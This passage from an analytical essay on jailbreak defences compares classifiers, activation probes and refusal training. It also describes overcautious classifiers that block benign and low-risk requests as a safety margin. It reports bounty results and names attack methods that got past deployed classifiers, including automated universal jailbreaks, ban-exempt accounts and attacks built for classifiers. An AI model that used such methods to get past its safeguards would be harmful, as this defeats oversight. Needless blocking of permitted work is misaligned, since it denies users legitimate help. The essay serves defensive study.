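z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, which leans towards harmless. The combination was more robust than either the probe or the classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe shares fewer blind spots with a separate classifier than two such classifiers share.

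In December 2025, the production system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of queries. Paid attackers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it. The one serious vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover and did not work on all eight questions.

This was the lowest rate of any system in the paper, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems. At the combined rate of the two earlier exchange-classifier systems, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two vulnerabilities. The comparison with the original pair of input and output classifiers is somewhat stronger, because at their rate the same number of attempts would have produced nearly four.

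In the bounty for the earlier cascade, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But a footnote reports that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty with no universal jailbreak is therefore decent evidence about what a moderately skilled person can do in a few dozen hours, but poor evidence about a well-equipped specialist.

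### Attacks built for classifiers

Testing a system only with attacks that ignore its classifiers can also make it look much stronger than it is. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open-source system with input and output classifiers that stopped every attempt by a standard attack. An attack designed for such systems succeeded 71% of the time. Their classifiers were general-purpose models given a few examples, so the 71% figure does not carry over to classifiers trained the way Anthropic's are.

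But deployed classifiers have also failed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reports that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Developing the attack took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The attack also took hundreds of thousands of queries, from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account that set off so many flags would probably have lost access. AISI recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of relying on a verdict about each one.

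The same announcement contains some of the best evidence in the verifier's favour. The automated attack targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, AISI used a basic jailbreak that a person had found. AISI regularly has to defeat both layers, and it describes such jailbreaks as "much easier to develop" than attacks on the classifiers.

### Classifiers on the models of 2026

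Classifiers seem to have made attacks harder mostly where developers have concentrated on a particular danger. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, reports that breaking safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering, and reports that a model's general capability explains only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, but AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had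 needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

Hacking is harder to classify than weapons chemistry because defenders do much of the same work as attackers. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk and low-risk uses that could serve either side, and benign uses. The high-risk group includes testing a company's defences by breaking in. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work in this group differ in who is doing it and with what authorization. The text of a request often doesn't show either, so Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the whole group. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin, which Anthropic made wider than for earlier models.

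In its June 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as the less capable Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, because the classifiers detect the tasks and route them to Opus. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognize undisguised hacking tasks, but the tests don't include attempts to disguise them. Anthropic later suspended the model for all users after the US government raised concerns about a jailbreak risk. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company described the risk as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Fable 5 has since returned.

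Some of the safety margin may have been unnecessary. In *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that classifiers intervened on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%, while measured robustness to attack changed little.

There is little independent evidence on the newest systems. AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and such access has been useful in the past. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences, which it then used to improve them. Some of AISI's other results on current models don't test the classifiers. In a July 2026 cyber evaluation, for instance, AISI had the developers' classifiers switched off to measure what the models could do without them.

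OpenAI has meanwhile put more work into the generator. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. The Astra system card credits new training techniques for robustness, and a separate OpenAI safety overview says the model refuses fewer harmless requests too. These are the company's own tests on two different models, so the new training may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the results suggest that refusal training can achieve more than the 14% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed.

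### No comparison at equal effort

The contrast between 95% and 14% shows that adding the classifiers worked. It is much weaker evidence that harm is intrinsically easier to recognize than to refuse, because the classifiers had one subject to learn, a large set of examples made for it, and their own training budget, while the generator's safety training had to cover every kind of harm.

Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers became more robust with more training data, more variations on each example and larger models. They also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier in three different ways. Smaller Haiku classifiers trained for the task were more robust than all three prompted versions, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. The larger model's weaker results without dedicated training suggest that recognizing harmful output is not simply easy.

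Another of their experiments suggests that much of the benefit did not come from reading the answer. They took a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype's bounty and measured how often each system gave an answer that passed the rubric.

| System | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16 |
| Model with refusal training | 14 |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2 |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5 |

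The baseline is probably low because participants had often changed the questions so much that even a full answer scored poorly. Most of the improvement came with the input classifier. It reads only the prompt, as the generator does when deciding whether to refuse, so its advantage did not come from seeing a finished answer. Its training and very strict threshold are more likely explanations. An output classifier alone might have done as well, but the paper does not report that test.

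The probe in the production system reads only the generator's activations, yet on recorded attacks it was almost as robust as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did flag more harmless scientific questions. The generator's own computations evidently contain much of the information needed to recognize these attacks. This is also what we would expect if models can learn to act on the harm they recognize, although the probe had the advantage of following the answer as the model wrote it.

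A fairer experiment would give a generator the same examples and training budget as the classifiers, adjust both systems to refuse the same share of harmless requests, and pay equally skilled teams to attack each one. Neither Anthropic paper reports such a comparison. The closest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who remark that in preliminary experiments, fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably generalize, for example from ordinary text to code. They give no figures, and training on past attacks differs from training on everything the classifiers received.

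A comparison at equal effort would also leave out the convenience of a separate classifier. Developers can retrain it without retraining the generator, or move its threshold without any training. Generators may be gaining a rough equivalent of an adjustable threshold. OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.
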